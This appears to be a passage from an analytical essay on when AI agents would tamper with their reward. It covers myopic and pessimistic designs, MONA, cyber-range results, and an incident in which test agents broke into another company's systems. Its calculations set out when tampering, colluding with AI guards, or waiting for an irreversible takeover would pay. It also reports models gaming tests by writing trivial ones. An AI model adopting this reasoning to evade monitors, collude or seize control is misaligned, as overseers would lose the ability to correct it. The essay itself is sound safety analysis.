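The researchers computed the agent's policy with *value iteration*, a method that works backwards from later rewards using full knowledge of how the grid responds to each action. The agent therefore didn't need to block the camera by accident to discover that this worked, and it blocked the camera when its horizon was long enough.

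That agent had a correct model of its world from the start. A planner that has to learn its model may be unsure what tampering would do. In the magic-box example, the agent can't learn from ordinary readings whether covering the camera would raise its reward, so it has to try covering it to be sure.

### When a test is worth its cost

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne make six assumptions, two of which concern this test. The second is that an advanced agent understands what it would gain and lose by learning something and is likely to act rationally on that understanding. The fourth is that the agent would lose little by testing the proximal model against the distal one.

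A short calculation shows when a rational agent would run the test. Suppose the agent is working honestly and considers covering the camera, for one step, with a sheet of paper marked "1". Let

- $p$ be the probability it gives to the proximal model;
- $g$ be the extra reward per step that tampering would bring if that model is true;
- $H$ be the number of steps left;
- $c$ be the cost of the test, such as the work the agent misses while running it.

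If the distal model is true, the agent loses $c$ and goes back to work. If the proximal model is true, it also pays $c$, but then gains $g$ at each remaining step. The expected gain is

$$(1-p)(-c) + p\,(gH - c) = pgH - c,$$

so the test is worth running when

$$pgH > c.$$

With $p = 0.01$, $g = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, testing is worthwhile if more than 1,000 steps remain. If $p$ is one in a billion, it is worthwhile only if more than ten billion steps remain. Cohen gave a similar example on the Hear This Idea podcast, in which an agent thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the test is worth at most about five billionths of a unit of reward to that agent, so it shouldn't bother running the test.

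Under the same rule, the more an agent initially favours the distal model, the more steps it must have left for the test to be worthwhile. The household robot in the earlier calculation favoured that model by 1,024 to 1. With the same $g$ and $c$, it should run the test if it has a little over 10,000 steps left. The chess program's odds of $10^{301}$ to 1 would require about $10^{302}$ steps, so it should never test.

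For an agent that discounts later rewards, $H$ becomes the sum of the discount factors, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this sum is 100, so the expected gain from the test is $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 100 = 0.1$, much less than the 1 unit of reward the agent loses by running it. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ the sum is 10,000 and the expected gain is 10, which exceeds that loss. Two agents with the same beliefs can therefore make opposite choices because one discounts later rewards less.

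Cohen thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce agents that reason like this. Designers could build the reasoning in, or it could emerge during training, because agents that choose well what to learn earn more reward. But many training methods explore much more crudely, by adding randomness to the agent's actions regardless of what there is to learn.

Cohen argues that a brilliant agent can usually come up with an experiment that sacrifices little reward. This is plausible for a robot that can pick up a sheet of paper, but much less so for a chess program with about 20 moves to choose from. Someone might also notice the test and shut the agent down. Suppose this happens with probability $q$, and honest work earns $v$ per step. The expected loss from shutdown is then about $qvH$, which grows with the horizon just as the gain does. If $qv$ is larger than $pg$,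 the test isn't worthwhile however long the horizon is. With the numbers above and $v = 0.5$, a 1 in 500 chance of shutdown is enough to make the test a net loss.

An agent may also learn the answer by accident. If a poster falls in front of the camera, the agent can see which number its reward follows, even if it would never have thought the test worth running.

### Agents that count only near-term reward

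The rule suggests making $H$ small as a safeguard. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently *myopic* agent, one that counts only reward in the near future, should not run the test, because the test takes up too much of that time.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a short horizon with physical isolation. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent maximises only the reward from the current episode. Its text can affect the outside world only after that reward is fixed, so seizing control of the outside world would not increase that reward.

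This agent also has less reason to experiment inside the room. It plans using only the most probable model of the world, so it assigns no value to testing the alternatives. When it does need to explore, a human mentor chooses its actions for the whole episode.

The paper points out that the agent might suspect that what counts is the reward number stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting some process that changes the number after the operator has left the room. This suspicion is another version of the proximal model. To make the agent dismiss it, the design gives less weight to models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. If modelling the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory, as the paper assumes, a strong enough penalty makes it very likely that the agent will eventually settle on harmless models for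 good. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

The agent gives up any project that lasts longer than an episode or requires it to act outside the room. It still has an incentive to persuade the operator that a wrong answer is right.

Farquhar and colleagues go further and cut the horizon to a single step, using a method that works with language models. Standard reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come later. Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, credits it only with

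$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn to take useful preparatory steps, but only if the overseer sees the point of them. In the camera grid, moving a block in front of the camera costs 0.01 and earns no approval, and the second block that it makes possible doesn't count. The fully myopic agent, guided by accurate approval, pushed one block into the hole as intended.

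MONA removes the reward for setting up a trick, but an agent can still find out that the trick works. In a coding experiment, the model wrote its own tests and then a program to pass them. Under standard training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its programs earned high observed reward but did badly on a separate, better set of tests. With MONA, the observed reward was lower but the programs were better. Models in both groups tried writing trivial tests during training, but only standard training reinforced it.

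MONA protects only against tricks that take more than one step. If a coding agent can overwrite its score with a single command and get the reward immediately, MONA does nothing to discourage it. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on results. In one experiment, approval depended on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model later made, and the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

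MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring.

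### Agents that plan for the worst case

A long-sighted agent can also avoid the test if it cares about the worst plausible outcome instead of the average one. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines such an agent. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, say 95 percent. For each plan, it finds the kept model under which the plan does worst, then picks the plan whose worst case is best.

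Suppose the agent gives the distal model a probability of 0.9 and the proximal model 0.1. Honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step. Covering the camera yields 1 under the proximal model but 0.3 under the distal model, because the work goes undone. Over $H$ steps, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Total if the distal model is true | Total if the proximal model is true |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | $0.6H$ | $0.6H$ |
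| Cover the camera for one step, then do whatever pays more | $0.6H - 0.3$ | $H$ |

An agent that maximises the average prefers the test when $H$ is seven steps or more. The pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, which are $0.6H$ for honest work and $0.6H - 0.3$ for the test, so it works honestly however large $H$ is.

The protection in this example lasts only while the agent still considers the distal model. If predictable camera errors raised the proximal model's probability to 0.96, the agent would keep only that model and would see covering the camera as safe.

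Cohen and Hutter's main theorem doesn't rely on the distal model. Take any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the agent seizing control of its reward channel. Among the agent's possible models is one that matches the real world exactly until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model before $E$ happens. As long as the agent keeps the model, any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero from then on. If $w_E$ is the model's initial probability, then the chance that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

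$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

For example, if $w_E$ is one in a million, setting $\beta$ to $1 - 10^{-8}$ gives at least a 99 percent chance. The designers don't need to describe $E$ or even think of it, provided it isn't too complex for the agent's models to represent. But if $E$ has already happened once, the theorem no longer applies.

The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent will also avoid beneficial actions that nobody has tried. It needs a mentor to show it new things, and it lets the mentor choose the action when the mentor might do much better. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and it asks for help less and less. It can do better than the mentor in simple cases, but the claim that it would do much better in complex ones is a conjecture. Cohen and Hutter call their argument about tampering informal. The full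 agent can't be computed, and Cohen told Hear This Idea that he was having trouble getting a practical version to work.

### What language models may already know

A language model may not need an experiment to discover that tampering works, because its training data describes unit tests, grading scripts and the ways people have cheated them. If this leaves the model almost certain that the number in a score file determines its reward, then $p$ is close to 1 and it has little left to test. This is an inference rather than an experimental result.

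A model may know how test scripts usually work but not where a particular one is or whether another program checks its output. A coding agent can often find out by opening the script and reading it, which takes little effort and looks like ordinary work. If reading the script reduces reward by 0.01 instead of 1, the agent in the earlier example needs only ten remaining steps instead of 1,000.

A language model often can't run Cohen's experiment, so what it has read may matter even more. An agent learns from covering the camera only if it then sees its reward, and language models often don't see theirs during training. Such a model has to rely on what it has read and what it can inspect, unless it tampers by chance and training reinforces the behaviour.

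If an agent has learned from text that tampering works, MONA should still discourage tampering that takes several steps, because it doesn't rely on the agent's ignorance. Pessimism depends on the agent's doubt, so it may work less well on a model that has read many accounts of successful tampering.

In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the main model could explain loopholes well before it began to cheat often, as one would expect if it worked them out before using them. But the flawed tests had been rewarding it throughout, so it may have learned partly by trial and error.

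## Condition four: the agent has the access and skill to tamper

An agent that knows tampering would raise its reward still has to be able to do it. It needs skill, such as being able to write software or persuade people. It also needs *affordances*, which are the actions its surroundings allow, such as editing a file or sending a message. The same agent, with the same skills, can have different affordances depending on where it is deployed.

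### One model in four settings

Suppose a company runs the same coding agent, with identical weights, in four settings.

- The test script is on the agent's machine, and the agent has permission to edit it. A single edit changes the score.
- The script is on the agent's machine behind a lock. The agent can edit it only if it is skilled enough to get past the lock.
- The script is on a separate machine, and the agent can only hand in code. If the engineers have isolated the script properly, skill at programming makes no difference.
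- The script is on a separate machine, but the agent can message the engineer who maintains it. The agent might get the script changed by persuading the engineer, so what counts is its skill at persuasion.

Whether a model can tamper with its reward therefore depends on the setting. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, cite an earlier paper by Stix and colleagues that focuses on permissions, affordances and deployment context because so little is known about how models' own abilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control.

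An agent's affordances depend partly on its skill, though. An agent that is good at breaking into computers can gain access that nobody gave it, as in the setting with the lock. Engineers who list what an agent can reach are therefore also guessing how skilled it is, and the list may be out of date when they upgrade the model.

### What each kind of tampering needs

The table gives tampering with human feedback, which Everitt and colleagues count as reward function tampering, a separate row because it takes different abilities.

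| Kind of tampering | Knowledge of the reward process | Access | Skill | Planned steps | Keeping the change in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the scoring rule | Where the rule is and how it produces the score | Permission to change the rule, or a way to gain it | Programming, plus computer security if the rule has protection | One if the rule is open to editing, many if not | Hard if engineers compare the rule with a clean copy or reinstall it |
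| Falsifying the rule's inputs | What the rule reads and which readings score well | Some control over a sensor, a log or the channel between them and the rule | Very little in some cases, expert skill in others | Few, unless several inputs have to agree | The agent may have to keep supplying false inputs as the world changes |
| Influencing the people or models that give feedback | What the judges see and how they decide | Any channel to the judges, often the agent's ordinary output | Persuasion, or an understanding of a model's weaknesses | One for a single verdict, many to change the judges' standards | Judges can compare notes or change their minds, and the company can replace them |

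Engineers can move a script to another machine, but they can't keep an agent's work away from the people who judge it, so the agent usually has access to its judges. The robot that put its hand between the camera and the object needed only the use of its own arm, and it had no skill in computer security.

How long a change has to last depends on the agent's horizon. If a coding agent cares only about its reward for the current task, a false score has to last only until the training system reads it. An agent that counts reward over years has to keep people from correcting the score for years, which is much harder.

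### Long tasks

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures how long a software task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before an AI system's chance of completing it falls to 50 percent. METR updated its figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase a year. Most of the multi-step tampering in the table would take an expert much less than a week if the defences were ordinary, so the number of steps is no longer much of an obstacle.

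Equal multiples on this scale do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. The recent gains are all in that range, so they are not an artefact of the similar difficulty of shorter tasks.

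A more serious limitation is that models do best at tasks with a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Changing a score is a checkable task, because the agent can look at the number afterwards. Predicting what a team of engineers will notice over the following year is much more like the tasks the models did badly on.

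### Breaking into computers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called *cyber ranges*, and tests whether models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through a range representing a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

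GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, that no security team was watching, and that AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the model will do in this area. The missing safeguards matter less for tampering than for criminal misuse, because they mainly restrict what users can get the model to do, and tampering depends on what the model could do on its own initiative.

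Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The success rate on challenges rated Easy rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra. It rose from 15 to 30 percent on Medium challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on Hard ones, but neither model solved any rated Elite. On a separate set of attack scenarios, the average rose from 27 to 59 percent. Gooding writes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra is also the first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability that OpenAI calls Critical. It found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself.

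A lock on the test script would have been a real barrier to a coding agent in early 2026. An ordinary lock probably isn't one for the best models at the end of that year, so the engineers would need unusually strong security or someone watching the agent.

### Knowing when it is a test, and handling people

An agent that wants to tamper unnoticed benefits from being able to tell a test from real use, but the evidence on whether models have the awareness this requires is contradictory. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control, covering models up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence to be slightly against models having *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of what they are and what situation they are in. The study with the soundest method found evidence against it, and the two positive studies could not separate self-knowledge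 from memorised text. Stricter scoring rules change the verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous ones could change it to "weakly plausible".

In OpenAI's metagaming research, by contrast, the late o3 checkpoint sometimes wrote during alignment tests that it might be in one. This is good evidence that a model can raise the possibility unprompted, but weaker evidence that it can tell tests from real use, since that would also require it not to report being tested when it isn't. The tests that Uuk and colleagues reviewed are also more than a generation old, so their negative verdict is little evidence about the Astra models.

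The same review found some positive evidence for persuasion, but it came from few studies or narrow experiments. Only two studies tested whether models can copy themselves to other machines, which would help an agent protect a change from people who try to undo it, and their results conflicted. None of the 19 studies gave good evidence that its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that this can't be fixed for the most dangerous abilities, because responsible researchers won't create realistic conditions in which a model could escape control.

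### Access in practice

Skill is easier to test than access, because companies rarely publish what their agents can reach. One indirect sign of access is how much AI development the agents do. METR examined this from inside the company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

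Agents could hardly contribute that much without working on the code, experiments and tests used to build new models. Some of them may therefore be able to reach parts of a reward process, either their own or at least a successor's. The estimate doesn't cover which permissions they have, or how many of their changes a person reads before they take effect.

### Whether lasting control is possible

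In the argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, an agent with a long horizon would need to do far more than edit one file. When an interviewer suggested that an agent could change its own code, Cohen replied that it would run a real risk of being shut down. In his model, the agent "would really have to take over the world", because it would have to set its reward to the maximum and also stop people from ever resetting it or running a different program.

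Assumption five is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably tamper with its reward. In his Hear This Idea interview, Cohen adds that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably discover any tampering scheme that exists.

One reason to accept the assumption is that nobody knows of an argument that rules lasting control out. How much this is worth depends on whether people would have found such an argument if control were in fact impossible. Suppose someone starts out thinking that control is as likely to be possible as not, and let $f$ be the chance that an impossible project would have been exposed as impossible by now. Having seen no such argument, this person should put the probability that control is possible at

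$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-f)} = \frac{1}{2-f}.$$

If $f$ is 0.9, the result is 91 percent. If $f$ is 0.1, it is 53 percent, barely different from the starting point.

$f$ is high for machines that would break a law of physics, because those laws are general and well tested, but it is low for struggles between intelligent opponents. Some banks are very hard to rob, yet nobody can prove that ten burglars could never rob them. So the lack of a known obstacle is poor evidence that lasting control is achievable, though it is still a good reason not to assume that it is impossible.

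If "rich enough" means only that some sequence of actions would work, the assumption is easy to satisfy, but the agent may have no way of finding that sequence, as with the twenty-character password on the test script. A brilliant agent would look for a way around the password, but whether one exists depends on the system. The argument therefore depends mostly on Cohen's added claim that the agent would find the scheme, which is about the agent's skill and information as much as its available actions.

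These grounds alone don't seem to me enough to call assumption five probable for the agents Cohen has in mind, which work in the world at large and deal with people.

### Whether the more capable side wins

Assumption six is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent in a game, if winning is possible. Cohen describes the game as a contest over resources, in which the agent seeks as much energy as possible to secure its reward, while people want some of that energy to grow food.

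People who expect the agent to get past its engineers' defences often point to chess. Someone playing a much stronger program can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play equally well, but can still be confident of losing. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes this point with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. So if engineers can't think of a way past their own defences, that is only weak evidence that the agent can't find one.

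But chess players start with equal pieces. A strong program that starts with few enough pieces can lose to an amateur, and with only a king it can't win at all, because a lone king can't deliver checkmate. An agent's affordances are like its pieces. The defenders act first, own the hardware and decide what the agent can reach, so they strongly influence whether it can win. If they make winning impossible, the agent fails even though assumption six remains true.

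Watching the agent also helps the defenders. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, gets the agent caught with probability $d$, and otherwise fails unnoticed, so that the agent can try again. If getting caught ends the matter, the chance that the agent eventually succeeds is

$$\frac{s}{s+d}.$$

If each attempt has a chance $s = 0.05$ of succeeding and $d = 0.2$ of being detected, the agent has a 20 percent chance of succeeding before it is caught. A more skilled agent might have $s = 0.2$ and $d = 0.05$, which raises that chance to 80 percent. If nobody is watching, $d$ is zero, and any agent with some chance of success will eventually succeed if it keeps trying. AISI's engineers chose the defences of Zero Energy before the Astra models attacked, and the models beat those defences every time. But there was no security team, so the models could fail any number of times.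 The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on fixed defences, but only weak evidence about defenders who respond to attacks.

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, goes further and proves that no AI can match or beat people in every game if people can read its strategy and choose the best response to it, and the AI can't predict them. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The total payoff grows as long as they continue, but each player does best by stopping just before the other one does. An AI that stops immediately earns less than ordinary people, who usually continue for a while. If the AI is fairly likely to continue, a person who has read its strategy can exploit that and earn more than it does.

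The theorem doesn't settle who would win a contest over a reward process, because an AI could lose the theorem's game and still win that contest. Ismail also accepts that the result fails if people can't read the AI's strategy. Nobody can yet read a large network's plans reliably from its weights. Engineers can run a copy in a simulated situation and see what it does, but that works only if the copy doesn't recognise the simulation.

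"Advanced" also covers many different skills. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that the important ones are strategic, such as persuading people, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years while adjusting plans. A system could be far better than any person at mathematics and programming without being better at these strategic skills. The 2026 evaluations fit this distinction, showing rapid gains in software and security but much weaker results where success depends on judgment.

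The defenders have weaknesses too. They may not realise they are in a contest, and they want the agent to be useful, so they keep giving it more access. Assumption six is most convincing for an agent with wide access and little supervision. Companies can avoid creating that situation, though doing so has drawbacks.

### AI systems as guards

Cohen doubts that other AI systems could stop an advanced agent when people are too slow or too weak to do so. AI guards no more capable than people would make little difference, in his view, and guards much more capable than people would satisfy assumptions one to four themselves, so they too would tamper if they could. The advanced agent could then offer to create a helper that takes control and gives all of them the maximum reward forever, provided the guards don't raise the alarm. Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. Adding guards to watch the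 guards doesn't help, because the same offer works at every level.

He expects two equally capable agents to cooperate as well. Most of what would secure one agent's reward, such as a system for deflecting comets, would also secure the other's, so they would have little to fight over.

An interviewer suggested giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen called this very unstable and compared it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides and hoping that the balls collide over the basket every time. He admitted that he had no real justification for the comparison, but he argued that if both agents act mainly by advising people, one gains a huge advantage once people come to believe that the other is out to get them. That advantage could go to an honest guard as easily as to a dishonest agent.

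The main objection is that Cohen's reply assumes that the guards would tamper, which is what it needs to show. A guard that counts only the reward for its current check would gain nothing from an offer of reward forever. Neither would a guard that aims to catch intruders rather than to collect reward for catching them. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates assumption two, and a company could use such agents as guards. They might be too cautious to run a business, but caution is less of a problem in a guard because its job is narrow.

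Even a guard that does want reward has to believe the offer. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step for honest work, but would earn 1 if the advanced agent kept its promise and nothing if the plan failed or the agent broke its word. It should accept only if it is more than 90 percent confident that the plan will work and the agent will keep its promise. Cohen could answer that the advanced agent would give up almost nothing by keeping its promise, which is plausible, but the guard would have to be sure of that before the agent took control.

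The number of guards also matters, because one report is enough to expose the plan. If ten guards each accept with probability 0.9 and decide independently, all ten accept only 35 percent of the time. But ten copies of the same model would not decide independently and would probably all accept or all refuse, so a company that wants this protection needs guards that work differently and have different goals.

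Some guards don't have to be intelligent. A short program that compares the test script with a stored copy can't be bribed, and it will detect a changed line however clever the agent is, as long as the agent can't access the program or the copy. Cohen's point that weak guards make little difference doesn't apply to a check this simple. But the check protects only the script. An engineer's decisions can't be checked this way, because there is no stored copy of the engineer's judgment to compare them with.

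## Condition five: tampering pays more than doing the task

An agent that wants reward and has the knowledge, access and skill to tamper with it will still choose not to if it expects more reward from doing the task.

### A single attempt

Suppose the coding agent earns an average of $h$ per step by writing good code. If it controlled the test script, it would earn 1 per step, the maximum. If it tries to take control and fails, the engineers shut it down and it earns nothing more. With $H$ steps left and a probability $p$ of success, the attempt is worth $pH$ and honest work is worth $hH$, so tampering pays only when

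$$p > h.$$

For an agent that averages 0.95 on its tasks, tampering pays more only if it has more than a 95 percent chance of succeeding. For an agent that averages 0.05, any chance above 5 percent is enough. The number of remaining steps doesn't affect these thresholds because it cancels out of the comparison.

This depends on the engineers reacting harshly. Suppose that after a failed attempt they only restore the script, discard that step's score and put the agent back to work. With $h = 0.9$ and 100 steps left, honest work yields 90, a failed attempt yields 89.1 and a successful one yields 100. The agent now gains from trying if its chance of success is above about 8 percent, rather than 90 percent.

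### Tasks the agent cannot do

If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so almost any chance of success is enough to make tampering the better choice. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) analyse the case where stopping also earns nothing and the only penalty for detection is losing the reward for the task. If an unauthorised attempt takes no effort or resources, it is then at least as good for the agent as stopping, and better unless detection is certain.

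Often the agent doesn't know whether a task is possible. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models an agent that gives probability $w$ to the task being impossible. Honest work costs it effort $e$, cheating costs it $k$, and a monitor detects cheating with probability $d$, in which case the agent loses its reward. "Cheating" here includes gaming as well as tampering. The expected payoffs are

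$$\text{honest work: } (1-w)(1-e), \qquad \text{cheating: } 1-d-k.$$

For example, if $e = 0.2$, $k = 0.05$ and $d = 0.6$, cheating yields 0.35 whatever the agent believes about the task. Honest work yields 0.8 if the agent is sure the task is possible, but less than 0.35 if it thinks the task is more than about 56 percent likely to be impossible.

An incident in July 2026 fits this pattern. OpenAI was testing agents on 898 hacking tasks when some of the agents broke into another company's systems to look for answers. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on a shared message board. This evidence is only suggestive, because agents would probably discuss the hardest tasks most anyway.

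Developers can change these payoffs without detecting more of the cheating. If they repair the flaw that cheating exploits, so that it never earns reward, cheating yields $-k$ and honest work is always at least as good. They can also reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, a reward of 0.5 for reporting beats the 0.35 from cheating. But the agent could then make false reports, so the developers have to check some of them and withhold the reward for any they find to be false. If they check a fifth of the reports, an agent that thinks the task has an even chance of being possible expects 0.45 from reporting and 0.4 from trying, so it gives up on a task that it might have solved.

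### When someone might find out later

So far, a successful attempt has lasted forever. But engineers can also discover an altered script after weeks of false scores. Suppose that at every step there is a 1 percent chance that someone finds the change and stops the agent before it collects that step's reward. The expected total from tampering over $H$ steps is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} 0.99^t = 99\,(1-0.99^H).$$

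With $h = 0.5$, the two choices compare as follows.

| Steps left | Honest work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 63 |
| 157 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99 |

Tampering yields more total reward up to about 157 steps, after which honest work yields more. The total from tampering never exceeds 99 because someone eventually stops the agent, while the total from honest work keeps growing.

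In the example where the agent needed five rounds to break a lock, a longer job made tampering *more* attractive. A longer job gives the agent more time to make up for what it gives up to get control, but the agent also loses more if someone stops it. The second effect is larger here because the agent gives up nothing to set up the tampering, and the tampering is easy to reverse.

Heavy discounting has the same effect as a short horizon. If the same example has no fixed end, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 expects a discounted reward of 5 from honest work and about 9 from tampering. At 0.99 the two are almost equal, and at 0.999 honest work is worth 500 and tampering about 90. Making an agent short-sighted can therefore make quick, careless tampering more attractive, even if it discourages slow, elaborate schemes.

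The table also assumes that nobody ever stops an honest agent. In practice, companies replace models that have done nothing wrong. If an honest agent also faces a 1 percent chance per step of being replaced, tampering earns twice as much as honest work over any horizon. Only the extra risk from tampering deters the agent. Over a very long horizon, honest work is worth roughly $h/a$ and tampering is worth roughly $1/b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the chances per step that someone stops the agent in each case. With $h = 0.5$, honest work is better only if tampering more than doubles the risk.

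### Waiting until tampering is secure

The agent can also work honestly until it is able to tamper in a way that nobody can reverse. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and knows that it can take permanent control after 300 of them. If it waits, it earns 150 from honest work and then 700 from tampering. The total of 850 is more than the 500 it would earn from honest work throughout or the 99 from tampering at once. If the takeover succeeds only with probability $s$ and failure ends all reward, the plan is worth $150 + 700s$. This is more than 500 when $s$ is above 0.5, the same threshold as for a single attempt. A long horizon therefore makes reversible tampering less attractive, but makes it more attractive to wait for a chance to tamper irreversibly.

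Michael Cohen used this reasoning when he told Hear This Idea that an agent that only rewrites its own code risks being shut down. He called only rewriting the code "a poor strategy for getting maximal reward forever". When an interviewer asked whether somewhat less advanced agents might cause smaller disasters, Cohen doubted it for the same reason.

The figures support Cohen as long as the agent has a long horizon, does reasonably well at its task and expects people to notice the tampering. Many agents won't meet these conditions. An agent whose honest work earns only 0.01 per step would need about 9,900 steps left for honest work to earn more than the reversible tampering in the table. An agent that expects its developers to replace it soon has little future reward to lose. Minor, visible tampering is therefore a poor strategy for the agent Cohen describes, but it can be a good one for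 other reward-seeking agents.

Waiting can also be a mistake for a patient agent. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of taking permanent control now, but would have a 90 percent chance in 100 steps. With 1,000 steps left, acting now is worth 600 and waiting is worth 860. If fewer than about 133 steps remain, it should act now. But if there is also a 1 percent chance per step that the developers replace it while it waits, the value of waiting falls to about 330, and the agent should act now even with 1,000 steps left. Frequent replacement may thus lead an agent to act before it is fully prepared, which makes an attempt more likely but also more likely to fail. All of this assumes that permanent control is possible.

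The essay *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* predicts that almost every reward function in the literature will eventually produce an AI that acts docile while secretly looking for a chance to do something like take over the world. One response is that developers reward actions over a limited period, so training should favour seizing power only if this increases reward within that period, which is currently short. This is a good reason to doubt that today's training rewards patient plots, but it doesn't show that AIs will be honest over short periods, when even reversible tampering can earn more reward than honest work.

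### Protecting the reward afterwards

Cohen's second claim is that an agent that has secured its reward would keep spending resources to protect it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera shows a person smiling. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. Cohen says the agent can always use more energy to build "an ever-more-secure fortress for its sensors", and always will, even to guard against a comet. He therefore expects such an agent to compete with people for energy.

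An agent that already receives the maximum reward can still have something to gain, because it maximises its *expected* total, which stays below the maximum as long as anything could go wrong. On the podcast, Cohen imagines that an agent could raise its chance of maximum reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. If the maximum is 1 per second, the reward over a million years would total about $3.2\times10^{13}$, and the improvement adds about 28 million to the expected total. Capping the reward at each step doesn't remove this gain. Maximising average reward instead of the total doesn't remove it either, because dividing every plan's total by the same number of steps doesn't change how the plans rank.

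Discounting makes the gain much smaller. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, all future reward is worth at most 100, so the same reduction in risk is worth less than 0.0001. If a comet defence took 5,000 steps to build, all the reward after its completion would be worth less than $10^{-19}$ today. An agent that already gets the maximum reward whatever it does might still build the defence, because the gain is above zero and it may have no better use for its time. But it would not give up even a small amount of reward for the extra security.

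Designers could try to create that disincentive by subtracting a penalty for energy use from the reward. Cohen observes that people intuitively sense that using energy is bad, but says it is unclear how to build this into an agent. One difficulty is that an agent that controls its observed reward can also remove the penalty. To prevent this, the penalty would have to be part of how the planner scores its plans, outside the process the agent has taken over. But designers who can build an objective like that may also be able to build one that gives the agent no reason to tamper, such as one that scores future states by the present reward function.

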